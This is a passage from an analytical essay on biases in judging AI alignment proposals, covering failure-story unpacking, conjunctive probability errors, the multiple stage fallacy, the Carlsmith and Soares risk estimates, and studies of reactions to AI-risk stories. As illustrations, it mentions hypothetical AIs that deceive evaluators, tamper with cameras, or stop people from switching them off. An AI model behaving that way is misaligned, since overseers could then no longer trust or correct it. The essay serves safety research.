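Searching for a lost person is closer to what a breaker does. Search planners divide an area on a map into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each one. They also assign a probability to the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the area. In *Cognition in the woods* (2012), Hill writes that the most common reason for a long delay in finding someone is that the person left the area and the planners were too slow to extend the search.

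Hill gave 32 experienced planners a map and a fictional case about a missing deer hunter. They first estimated the chance that he was inside or outside the marked area. Half then judged five segments inside the area one by one, while the rest judged five routes by which he could have left it. Finally, everyone repeated the original estimate.

The separate estimates were much too high. Planners who judged the five segments had given the hunter an average 82 percent chance of being inside the area, but their estimates for the segments totaled 107 percent. Planners who judged the exit routes had given him a 19 percent chance of being outside, but their estimates for the routes totaled 72 percent.

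The overall estimates barely changed. Planners who considered the exit routes raised their estimate of the chance that the hunter was outside from 19 to 22 percent, while those who considered the segments lowered theirs from 16 to 14 percent. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had examined in detail. Experience didn't appear to help. Eight of the 16 more experienced planners did so, compared with 3 of the 16 less experienced ones, though that difference could have been due to chance.

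These results suggest that a list alone may not change a reviewer's overall impression much. It has a larger effect if someone estimates each item separately and then adds up the estimates.

When a team searches a segment and finds nobody, planners use Bayes' theorem to lower the probability of that segment and raise all the others, including the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. If they start with too low a figure for the rest of the world, they will take too long to look there.

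The same calculation applies to a review. Suppose a reviewer thinks a proposal has a 50 percent chance of being sound, a 40 percent chance of having a flaw of a known kind, and a 10 percent chance of having a flaw of an unknown kind. The reviewer then does a search that would catch 90 percent of known flaws and no unknown ones, and finds nothing. This reduces the 40 points for known flaws to 4, leaving a total of 64 points. The proposal now has a 50/64, or 78 percent, chance of being sound, and the chance of an unknown flaw has risen from 10 to 16 percent. Another reviewer who started with 58 percent for a sound proposal and only 2 percent for unknown flaws would be 91 percent sure after the same search that the proposal was sound.

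### When a longer list is reassuring

Several experiments have found that listing a failure can make failure seem less likely, the opposite of the results described so far. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students in Britain and the United States to judge the likelihood of various events. One example described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that she hates some types of pets. For others, the wording was "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets".

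All three questions describe the same event. Across the items, the average estimate was 56.2 when the question named no example, 57.3 when it named a typical example, such as tarantulas, and 44.6 when it named an atypical one, such as horses. In an earlier experiment, people judged death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less probable than death from a natural cause.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues proposed that people understand a general category through its typical members. A plain question about pets a child might hate already brings spiders to mind, so naming tarantulas adds nothing. Naming horses makes people include an unlikely case, and they seem to average it with the others when they should add it. The atypical example lowered the estimate only when it was part of what students were judging. Those who just memorized a list of words containing "horses" before answering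 the plain question still gave an average estimate of 55.0.

If people average in this way, adding an alternative can make an event seem less likely than one of its parts. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people thought Linda was more likely to be a journalist than to be "a journalist or a realtor". This is the reverse of the conjunction fallacy, and it is an error because "A or B" can never be less probable than A.

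Support theory, as Tversky and Koehler stated it, can't explain these results, because it implies that unpacking never reduces support. Hadjichristidis and colleagues kept the idea that people judge probability from support, but suggested that people average support when judging by resemblance and add it when judging by frequency. Sloman and others showed in further work in 2004 that a partial list of examples could lower an estimate.

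Karmarkar and Kupor, in *The Unlikelihood Effect* (2022), found that even a complete list of causes can lower an estimate if it gives the probability of each one. They told 376 people that everyone had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from flea bites. One group was given only the name of one flea as a cause. A second group read about seven kinds of flea that could transmit the infection, and a third also read the percentage for each kind, such as 8 percent. All three groups then rated the likelihood of infection on an unnumbered slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely".

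On a hidden scale from 0 to 100, the average slider position was 56 for people who saw one cause, 61 for those who saw seven, and 48 for those who saw seven with their percentages. All three groups knew that the total was 58 percent. The slider measured how likely the infection felt, so they may not have miscalculated anything, but many decisions depend on how likely a danger feels.

In another experiment, one group read that a drug caused headaches in 70 percent of patients by interacting with a protein. A second group also read that another 0.001 percent got headaches through a different protein. The second group rated the risk lower on average, at 6.9 out of 10 compared with 7.5, even though the total risk they read about was slightly higher. The two groups found the information equally credible. Karmarkar and Kupor think that seeing a small probability prompts people to consider why the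 event might not happen, which makes the total seem lower. The effect also occurred with good outcomes, so wishful thinking doesn't explain it.

Both findings could matter for strange failure stories. People asked whether a proposal could fail probably think of a familiar failure, such as an AI that deceives its evaluators. Asking whether "the AI's concepts fail to match human ones, or it fails in some other way" covers the same possibilities but starts with one that many readers would consider odd. If the result about pets carries over, those readers will think failure less likely than if the breaker had given no example. Experienced alignment researchers may find mismatched concepts quite typical, so the example should lower their estimates less.

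The order in which reviewers find failures could make this worse. If breakers start with familiar failures and builders repair the proposal to prevent them, the stories left for later rounds will often be strange. Reviewers can reasonably worry less once the familiar failures are fixed, but the strangeness of the remaining stories could reassure them more than the fixes justify, just when the group is deciding whether to stop.

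### Four described failures and everything else

The following example uses invented figures to show how an omission could change a verdict. A review group has described four ways a proposal could fail:

- the system tampers with the cameras (3 percent);
- its reporter tells people whatever they would believe (2 percent);
- its concepts don't match human ones (2 percent);
- a thief copies the model (1 percent).

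Suppose, for simplicity, that at most one failure can occur. Nobody in the group has thought of three further failures, each with a 2 percent chance, although its members would accept those figures if somebody described the failures. Everything else adds another 2 percent. The total risk is therefore 16 percent, with 8 points from the failures already described and 8 from the rest.

Suppose the group is as insensitive to omissions as the students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches. It adds about a sixth of the missing 6 points to its residual category, which it puts at 3 percent when it should be 8, and estimates the total risk at 11 percent. If it did as well as the mechanics, its residual would be about 4.5 percent and its total about 12.5 percent.

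The builder then changes the proposal so that none of the four described failures can happen. The real risk falls to 8 percent and the group's estimate falls to 3 percent, so the group now counts only three-eighths of the risk, down from about two-thirds. A reviewer who accepts risks of up to 5 percent will pass the proposal, and would also pass it with the mechanics' residual estimate of 4.5 percent. The repair made the proposal safer, but the reviewers' estimate now depends entirely on the residual category, which they judge least accurately.

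Some engineers can check their estimate for a residual category against past failures. Slovic and colleagues noted that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when people first filled the reservoir. An engineer whose listed causes had a combined probability of one in a million would know that the list was incomplete. Researchers have no such record for AI systems more capable than any that exist. They do know how often new counterexamples have surprised them, which is some reason to give the residual category a large share of the probability.

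### Correct numbers for detailed scenarios

A risk assessment can mislead its readers even if every probability in it is correct. Suppose an assessor wants to examine the most likely ways a system could fail. Fitting details make a story more believable, so the assessor picks a few detailed scenarios, calculates the probability of each, and gets very small numbers. Readers see that even the most plausible failures are extremely unlikely and conclude that the design must be safe.

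A scenario's probability may be small only because the scenario is detailed. A dangerous design might have a 50 percent chance of tampering with its cameras. Suppose an assessor considers only the scenario in which it tampers by gaining access through its configuration files (1 in 10), enlisting an outside attacker by email (1 in 20) and acting in its third week of use (1 in 50), where each chance assumes that the earlier parts of the story are true. The whole scenario has a probability of 1 in 20,000. For a design a hundred times less likely to tamper, the same scenario would have a probability of 1 in 2 million. Both figures look tiny, and a reader who sees only one of them can't tell which design it belongs to.

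A reader who admits that the assessor may have missed something can still make this mistake. The general event "the system tampers with its cameras" is 10,000 times as likely as the detailed scenario in the assessment. But a reader who thinks the detailed scenario is the most likely way for the system to fail may assume that the missing scenarios are even less likely, and that adding a few of them would hardly change the total. Karmarkar and Kupor's results suggest that putting a small number beside each scenario would make readers feel even safer.

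Assessments of detailed scenarios can still be useful. If a detailed scenario has a high probability, the general failure must be at least as probable, so the assessment has found a real problem. A low probability shows much less, unless the scenarios together cover nearly all the ways the system could fail.

At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran too close together, and one fire damaged all five of the reactor's emergency cooling systems. Slovic and colleagues used the fire to show that experts often overlook how one event can disable systems that are supposed to be independent. They also quoted a government committee that reviewed a major study of reactor accidents and was "certain that the error bands are understated", though it couldn't tell by how much.

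### When lists make review harsher

These effects mostly lead to false acceptance. People give too little weight to failures that nobody has described, strange examples can make failure in general seem less likely, and small probabilities for detailed scenarios can make a dangerous design look safe.

Lists can also have the opposite effect. A breaker who names many familiar failures without giving their probabilities will probably make the total risk seem higher than if they had simply stated it. Adversarial review encourages this because breakers describe failures at length, while "the method works" usually remains a single entry.

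Fox and Clemen's account suggests how this could happen. Suppose a reviewer believes that a proposal has a 10 percent chance of failing, but gives one-fifth of the weight to an equal split among the listed options. If the options are "works" and "fails", an equal split puts failure at 50 percent, so the reviewer's estimate is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10, or 18 percent. If somebody divides "fails" into four separate failures, an equal split puts failure at 80 percent, and the estimate rises to 24 percent. A reviewer who accepts risks of up to 20 percent would pass the proposal with the short list and reject it with the long one, without learning anything new.

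Whether reviewers overestimate or underestimate the risk therefore depends partly on whether the builder has addressed the listed failures. Until then, a long list can lead reviewers to overestimate the risk from those failures. Once the builder has addressed them, the remaining risk comes from failures left off the list, which reviewers are likely to underestimate.

Omissions matter even under Christiano's worst-case rule, because a reviewer who underestimates what is missing will stop searching too soon.

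## Chains of steps and lists of failures

A verdict on a proposal usually combines many smaller judgments. A proposal may work only if ten safeguards all work, and it fails review if a reviewer accepts even one of ten failure stories. Small errors in these judgments can add up to a large error in the verdict. They can make review harsher or more lenient, depending partly on whether success requires every step or only one.

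### Bets on seven marbles

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between two gambles. One depended on a single event, such as drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other depended on a series of draws, with the marble put back each time.

In one version, people won the series gamble if they drew a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red. The chance of that is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, but most people preferred it to the even bet. In another version, they won if they drew at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52, but most people preferred the even bet. They seem to have started from the chance of a single draw, 90 or 10 percent, and adjusted too little. The chance of winning each series gamble was only about two percentage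 points from that of the even bet, so the choices show the direction of the error better than its size.

An AI catastrophe would be a unique event, not a repeated one. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, tested both kinds, with and without causal links between the events. People's strategies varied with the situation, but they overestimated the chance that several events would all happen.

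Nobody knows the true probability of a unique event. Much of this research compares people's estimate for a whole series with the product of their estimates for its parts, and a gap between the two doesn't show which is wrong. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success if the earlier ones succeed, so the whole plan has a 77 percent chance. Someone guesses 70 percent for the whole plan and 80 percent for each step. The 70 percent guess is much closer to the truth than the product of the step guesses, which is 33 percent, but comparing the two makes the 70 percent look like an overestimate.

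Bar-Hillel's bets avoid this problem because their odds are known. Tversky and Kahneman drew on these bets when they warned that scenarios make a plan's success seem more likely than an equally probable failure.

If a proposal needs all ten of its safeguards to work, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A reviewer who starts from 95 percent and adjusts too little will be too confident in the proposal and review it less strictly. The same happens if the reviewer starts from each safeguard's 5 percent chance of failure, because they will then put the chance of at least one failure well below the correct 40 percent.

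A failure story is also a chain of steps, so the same bias can help the breaker. A story with four steps, each 80 percent likely given the earlier ones, has a probability of 0.41. That is also the probability that at least one of five independent failures happens if each has a 10 percent chance. Bar-Hillel's result suggests that reviewers will overestimate the story's probability and underestimate the list's. As with Linda the journalist or realtor, they may even judge a longer list less likely than one of its entries. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that this error is very common and that it doesn't happen because people take "or" to exclude both.

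The bias also changes direction if any one of the safeguards is enough to prevent disaster. A catastrophe then requires all ten to fail, and people tend to overestimate the probability of such a chain. If the safeguards are independent, the chance is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. That figure is not credible, because a shared weakness, like the cable fire at Browns Ferry, could disable all ten together. If such a weakness has even a 1 percent chance of doing so, the risk is at least 1 percent, about 100 billion times higher.

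### One accepted story is enough

Adversarial review also pushes in the other direction, toward rejecting sound proposals, even when reviewers are unbiased. A proposal has to survive every failure story, so each new story gives the reviewer another chance to reject the proposal by mistake.

A careful reviewer who correctly judges 90 percent of coherent stories and 90 percent of incoherent ones can still reject most sound proposals. Suppose a breaker tells ten incoherent stories against a sound proposal, and the reviewer rejects the proposal after accepting any one of them. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance of rejection is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

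Suppose a proposal has a real flaw, and one of the ten stories describes it. To pass this proposal, the reviewer has to dismiss both the coherent story and the other nine. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4 percent. The following table compares this with a review in which the breaker tells only one story, which is coherent if the proposal is flawed and incoherent if it is sound. It assumes that half of all proposals are sound.

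| | One story | Ten stories |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals that pass | 90% | 35% |
| Flawed proposals that pass | 10% | 4% |
| Chance that a passed proposal is sound | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a rejected proposal is flawed | 90% | 60% |

The nine extra stories don't change how informative a pass is, because they eliminate sound and flawed proposals at the same rate, but they make a rejection much less informative.

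To keep false rejections at 10 percent with ten stories, the reviewer could wrongly accept only about 1 percent of incoherent ones. With fifty stories, the limit would be about 0.2 percent. Researchers who run many statistical tests on the same data have the same problem, since some tests will give a positive result by chance.

The 65 percent figure assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. If all ten stories are variations on one idea, and a reviewer fooled by one is fooled by all, the chance of a false rejection stays at 10 percent. Real reviews probably fall between these extremes. A breaker who keeps returning to the cameras adds less risk of false rejection than one who tries ten unrelated ideas, but also checks fewer of the places where real flaws might be.

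Repetition can also help the builder, who can keep offering new proposals until one survives. If a group tries twenty flawed proposals, each with a 4 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 55 percent. So over a long search, a group can reject most of the sound proposals and still end up accepting a flawed one. The group needs to know how many proposals it tried before it can judge the one that survived.

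### The multiple stage fallacy

People can also misjudge a chain of steps by estimating the probability of each step and multiplying. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump about a 50 percent chance at each, which implies 1 chance in 64, and put his overall chance at 2 percent. By the following March, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's method would have given him a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

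Yudkowsky, in *the multiple stage fallacy*, used this forecast to illustrate an error he thought was common. Someone lists the stages that an outcome must pass through, assigns each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. He identified three problems:

1. Each probability should assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little, because merely imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one would.
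2. The outcome may be reachable by another route, so some of the listed stages may be unnecessary.
3. People prefer moderate probabilities. If they hesitate to go above 80 or 90 percent, a long enough list of stages will make anything look improbable.

The second problem also affected Silver's forecast, though Yudkowsky thought it mattered little there. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the same error, notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a contested convention, which Silver had listed as the sixth.

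One wrong forecast is weak evidence against a method, because events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky, who called the whole approach "a doomed methodology", accepted that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable. His stronger complaint was that anyone who had seen Trump pass four stages should have expected him to do well in the next two.

He also criticized an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied many probabilities to judge whether doctors could revive people frozen after death. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each figure conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no other route nearly as likely. He had also wanted a high answer, because he planned to sign up if he got one. Kaufman agreed that it is very hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded, but he defended the method. Businesses often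 estimate each step between a customer's first visit and a purchase, and in his view this works much better than guessing the overall rate. He wanted to see more cases, both successes and failures, before anyone called the method a fallacy.

Kaufman has the mathematics on his side. For any four events,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

where the bar means "given that". This is true by definition, whether or not the events are related, so multiplying can't itself be the mistake. The errors come from using the wrong probabilities or from treating this one path as the only path. Yudkowsky's claim is best understood as a psychological one, that people can't reliably supply the numbers the formula needs. Two disputed examples aren't enough to show that.

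This claim also explains how people can both overestimate and underestimate a chain. Bar-Hillel's participants judged a whole series at once and overestimated its probability. People who commit the multiple stage fallacy estimate each step separately, multiply the estimates, and get a total that is too low. A reviewer who thinks a failure story seems too convincing might break it into steps to correct for this, and end up underestimating its probability.

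### Six premises about AI

The best-known dispute over this method in AI safety concerns *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), a report by Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report considers AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform people at tasks that bring power. It divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to the report's first public version with his own rough figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021).

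| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
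| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **69%** |

Carlsmith anticipated the objection, warning that people may treat premises as less connected than they are, that adding premises tends to lower the overall probability, and that catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He added a percentage point or two for the last possibility. When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. In a note from May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

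Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises, which again gave about 5 percent. This agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because he had deliberately made the versions consistent. He said that the exercise probably did little to remove bias.

Soares argued that the answer might come from the structure of the argument. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain by staying near 50 percent on every step, *n* steps will push the total toward 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them. Soares then tested this on himself. He assigned 85, 95 and 95 percent to the premises of the three-premise version, for a total of 77 percent. He guessed that six premises would give him a lower total, and they gave 69 percent. The drop fits his theory, but he was one person who chose his numbers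 quickly and expected this result.

Carlsmith had tried restating the premises as reasons that things would go well, but Soares pointed out that this didn't fix the problem. Catastrophe still required all six premises to be true, so survival required only one to be false, and moderate guesses for each premise push the probability of survival toward 63 in 64. He thought a fairer check was to write an argument in which survival also needs several things to go right. His example required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that took alignment seriously. With illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent.

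Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival really needed all three conditions. Suppose there is a 22.5 percent chance that all three hold, in which case humanity survives, and that humanity otherwise has a 20 percent chance of survival. The total chance of survival is then 22.5 + 0.2 × 77.5, or 38 percent. Soares's version leaves out the other routes to survival, which is the same weakness he and Yudkowsky criticized in others.

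Carlsmith's broader answer was that some claims do require several separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thought the risk argument needed at least three distinct claims: that advanced AI arrives, that aligning it is difficult, and that people fail to align it. He preferred to look for whatever connects the premises and make that a separate premise.

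### When the steps share a cause

Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for its six premises, and those who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the others higher probabilities too. Of the 15 pairs of premises, 13 were positively correlated. This is only suggestive, because there were few reviewers and all 15 correlations came from the same people. Some reviewers may also be more pessimistic than others overall, which could produce these correlations even if no premise makes the next more likely.

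But those differences matter to someone who is unsure which reviewers are right. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to two views of AI. On the pessimistic view, each of six steps has a 90 percent chance, and on the optimistic view each has a 30 percent chance. The average for every step is 60 percent, and 0.6⁶ is about 5 percent. That is the wrong calculation, because one view is right about all six steps. The correct one is

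0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 0.27

or 27 percent. The same answer comes from multiplying properly conditioned steps. When the first step happens, the pessimistic view becomes more likely, so the reader should expect the second step with a probability of 75 percent. The remaining steps get 84, 88, 89 and 90 percent. Someone who thought 60 percent sounded suitably cautious would probably find that last figure overconfident, but it follows from the reader's original uncertainty.

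Carlsmith's figures don't rise steadily like this, but he may still have conditioned correctly, because his premises differ in difficulty. Losing control of the world is a much larger event than causing a trillion dollars of damage. The example shows only how much conditioning badly could change an estimate.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, made the same criticism more recently in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog had estimated a 2.6 percent risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. He gave a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30 percent that ordinary training fails to align them, 30 percent that better methods fail too, 40 percent that people don't stop after a near miss, and 80 percent that the AI can then defeat humanity. Changing the three middle figures to 50, 50 and 60 percent would raise the estimate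 to about 11 percent.

The blogger knew about the multiple stage fallacy and said he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. Harms replied that intending to do so wasn't enough. He objected especially to falling back on general uncertainty at each step. As a parody, he imagined someone giving humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99 percent feels reasonable for a year nobody knows much about. That implies a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone. In this example, splitting makes catastrophe look likely, because humanity has to survive every year.

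### The same charge against pessimists

Pessimists sometimes argue this way. They point out that developers can test and correct an AI while it is weaker than people, but it must still behave well once it is too powerful to correct. Many things will change between those two situations, and handling even one change badly could be fatal. If there are 24 such changes, and developers have a 95 percent chance of handling each one well, their chance of handling them all well is 0.95²⁴, or 29 percent.

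An optimist can answer that this is the multiple stage fallacy. If the true chance of success were 90 percent, each of the 24 steps would need a probability of about 99.6 percent, which few people would assign. Image generators learned to draw hands and birds and to combine colors attractively through the same training process, so these successes weren't independent. Someone who treated them as separate steps, any of which might fail, could have wrongly concluded that AI would never make good pictures.

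Image generators support the optimist's claim that one process can solve many problems together, but they don't show that it will do so on the first attempt. Early image generators made strange pictures, which did little harm, and developers improved them over many attempts. The pessimist's argument is about a change after which there may be no second attempt.

The arithmetic depends heavily on whether it does. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that whatever makes the AI behave well in testing also carries over to every new situation. If it doesn't, each of the 24 changes has an even chance of causing a failure, independently of the others. Each step then has a 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 chance of going well, which is still 95 percent. But the chance that all 24 go well is

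0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5²⁴ ≈ 0.90

instead of 0.29. The failures have become concentrated in the one case in ten where the good behavior doesn't carry over, and about half the steps then go wrong together. The optimist still needs a reason to believe in that 90 percent. The pessimist needs a reason to think that the 24 problems are separate, and a count of them doesn't supply one.

### What a reviewer has to know first

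A reviewer has to know which steps an outcome requires before multiplying their probabilities. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on a forum about doing good effectively, contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold, with a 2022 argument by Soares in which any of several conditions is enough for catastrophe. It describes both as simplifications, since a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third, which is enough on its own, holds. If the first two each have a 50 percent chance, the third has a 10 percent chance, and all three are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about 33 percent. Requiring all three would give 2.5 percent, and requiring any one would give 78 percent.

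The reviewer also has to know whether each step's probability was estimated assuming the earlier steps had happened. If so, and the estimates are right, their product is the chance that every step happens. If not, that chance could fall anywhere in a wide range, depending on how much the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

| Calculation | If independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Ten safeguards at 95%, all needed: chance that all work | 60% | 50% to 95% |
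| Twenty-four steps at 95%, all needed: chance that all go well | 29% | 0% to 95% |
| Ten safeguards at 95%, any one enough: chance that all fail | 1 in 10 trillion | 0% to 5% |
| Ten incoherent stories, each accepted 10% of the time: chance of accepting at least one | 65% | 10% to 100% |

The low end of the first row, 50 percent, occurs if no two safeguards ever fail together, because their ten 5 percent risks then add up to a 50 percent chance of failure. The high end, 95 percent, occurs if they always fail together. If a builder tests each safeguard separately and finds that it works 95 percent of the time, the tests show only that the proposal's chance of working is between 50 and 95 percent. Testing the safeguards together would narrow that range.

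A story's likelihood doesn't matter under Christiano's worst-case rule, so a builder can't dismiss a failure story by dividing it into 24 steps and multiplying their probabilities.

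## What happens when people read stories about AI risk

In most of the experiments so far, participants made judgments about bank tellers, car engines or lost hunters. Fewer studies have had people read about AI. Most of these measured how worried people felt or how much they agreed with a statement, and only a few asked for a probability.

The three answers can change independently. A parent who reads about a child breaking an arm on a trampoline may worry more about trampolines without coming to believe that such accidents are more common. The conjunction rule also doesn't apply to concern. It is a mistake to think "an AI designs a nerve agent and a man dies of it" more probable than "an AI designs a nerve agent", but not to worry more about the first.

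### What raises concern

For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward led an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Every story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics about the scale of the problem. All the stories raised people's concern about AI risks, but the versions about a victim raised it significantly more.

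Participants also rated the victim stories as more vivid. Ward and her colleagues attributed the difference in concern to vividness, based on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. This explanation is less certain than the difference itself, because the researchers controlled which version people read but not how vivid it seemed to them, and a story may seem vivid because it is worrying. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one not taken from a news report. It is the closest of the set to a failure story, though it concerns a weapon rather than a flawed training method.

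A later experiment varied the amount of detail more directly. *Study Report*, by Travis M. and published by the website Clearer Thinking, describes how 403 US adults rated 16 concerns about AI in October 2025, on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). About half read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the others also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer description included a short failure story in which an inventor tells a system to make as much money as possible, and the system stops anyone from switching it off because a shutdown would cost it money.

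The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. Travis M. concluded that the extra information made no difference, but the study may have been too small to show that. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, which is only a guess, the data would be compatible with effects from a very slight decrease to an increase of about 0.3 points. The observed increase would then be about 0.17 standard deviations, the same as the average effect of vivid messages on attitudes after Blondé and Girandola removed outlying studies. Some of the longer descriptions also included reassuring points. The one on biased algorithms said that human bias may be harder to fix, and the one on AI suffering began by saying that, as far as anyone knows, AIs are not conscious.

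Adding a date to a story seems to have little effect even on concern. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which people read that AI capable of threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given 2026 or 2030 were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060. Readers can't tell from a date how the jobs would disappear, just as they can't tell from "in its third week of use" how a system could tamper with cameras.

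People can also report a change in their views that a before-and-after comparison might not confirm. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79 percent of participants said their concern had increased after they spent an average of three minutes with material about catastrophic risks. They judged their own change of mind just after reading how serious the risks were, so many could probably guess which answer Wilson hoped for.

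### Experts who read a vivid scenario

Members of the public may react differently from people who know the field. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He randomly gave each one of four texts:

- an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell;
- an essay by Bill Joy that warns about several technologies;
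- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that mentioned neither human extinction nor AI that surpasses scientists.

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Their answers moved slightly toward greater concern, but the change was not significant. The vivid scenario had about the same effect as the magazine article.

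This is weak evidence that experts resist vivid stories. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A comparison of two groups that size would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, and the average effect of vividness in Blondé and Girandola's review was 0.31. The texts also had different authors and made different arguments, so even a clear result wouldn't have isolated the effect of vivid writing.

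One expert participant complained in a comment of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another participant objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph. The first treated the drama of the text as a reason to doubt it. Such readers might reject a sound failure story because a breaker told it dramatically.

Few of Field's participants resembled the people who review alignment proposals. About 9 percent, or roughly ten people, were AI safety researchers. Sixty-three percent of all participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Many failure stories rely on this idea, which is that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on.

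### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with a much larger sample of the general public, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

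Hoes and Gilardi first asked how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. They later worried that this question mixed several judgments, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also found an increase of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The capability question partly resembles Christiano's, since it covers what AI could do as well as what it will do. The headlines may therefore have influenced people's sense of what is possible, though the question's wording doesn't allow a firm conclusion.

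The experiments also bear on the worry that a striking failure story makes reviewers forget other failures. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third, larger study, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that the headlines did not consistently distract people from present harms. But participants rated harms that the researchers had listed, whereas a reviewer has to think of the other failures first. The headlines might interfere with that even if they don't change the ratings.

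*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 960 US participants that used 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot. In one, based on a real incident, the owner of a dog with diarrhea asks for advice, and the chatbot recommends euthanasia and lists clinics that will perform it. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that began with the developers' choices, such as how they had collected their data. These failures are everyday ones rather than catastrophes, but here too people found it harder to think of causes they couldn't see.

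### Before and after a talk on extinction

In a few studies, researchers asked people directly for probabilities. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

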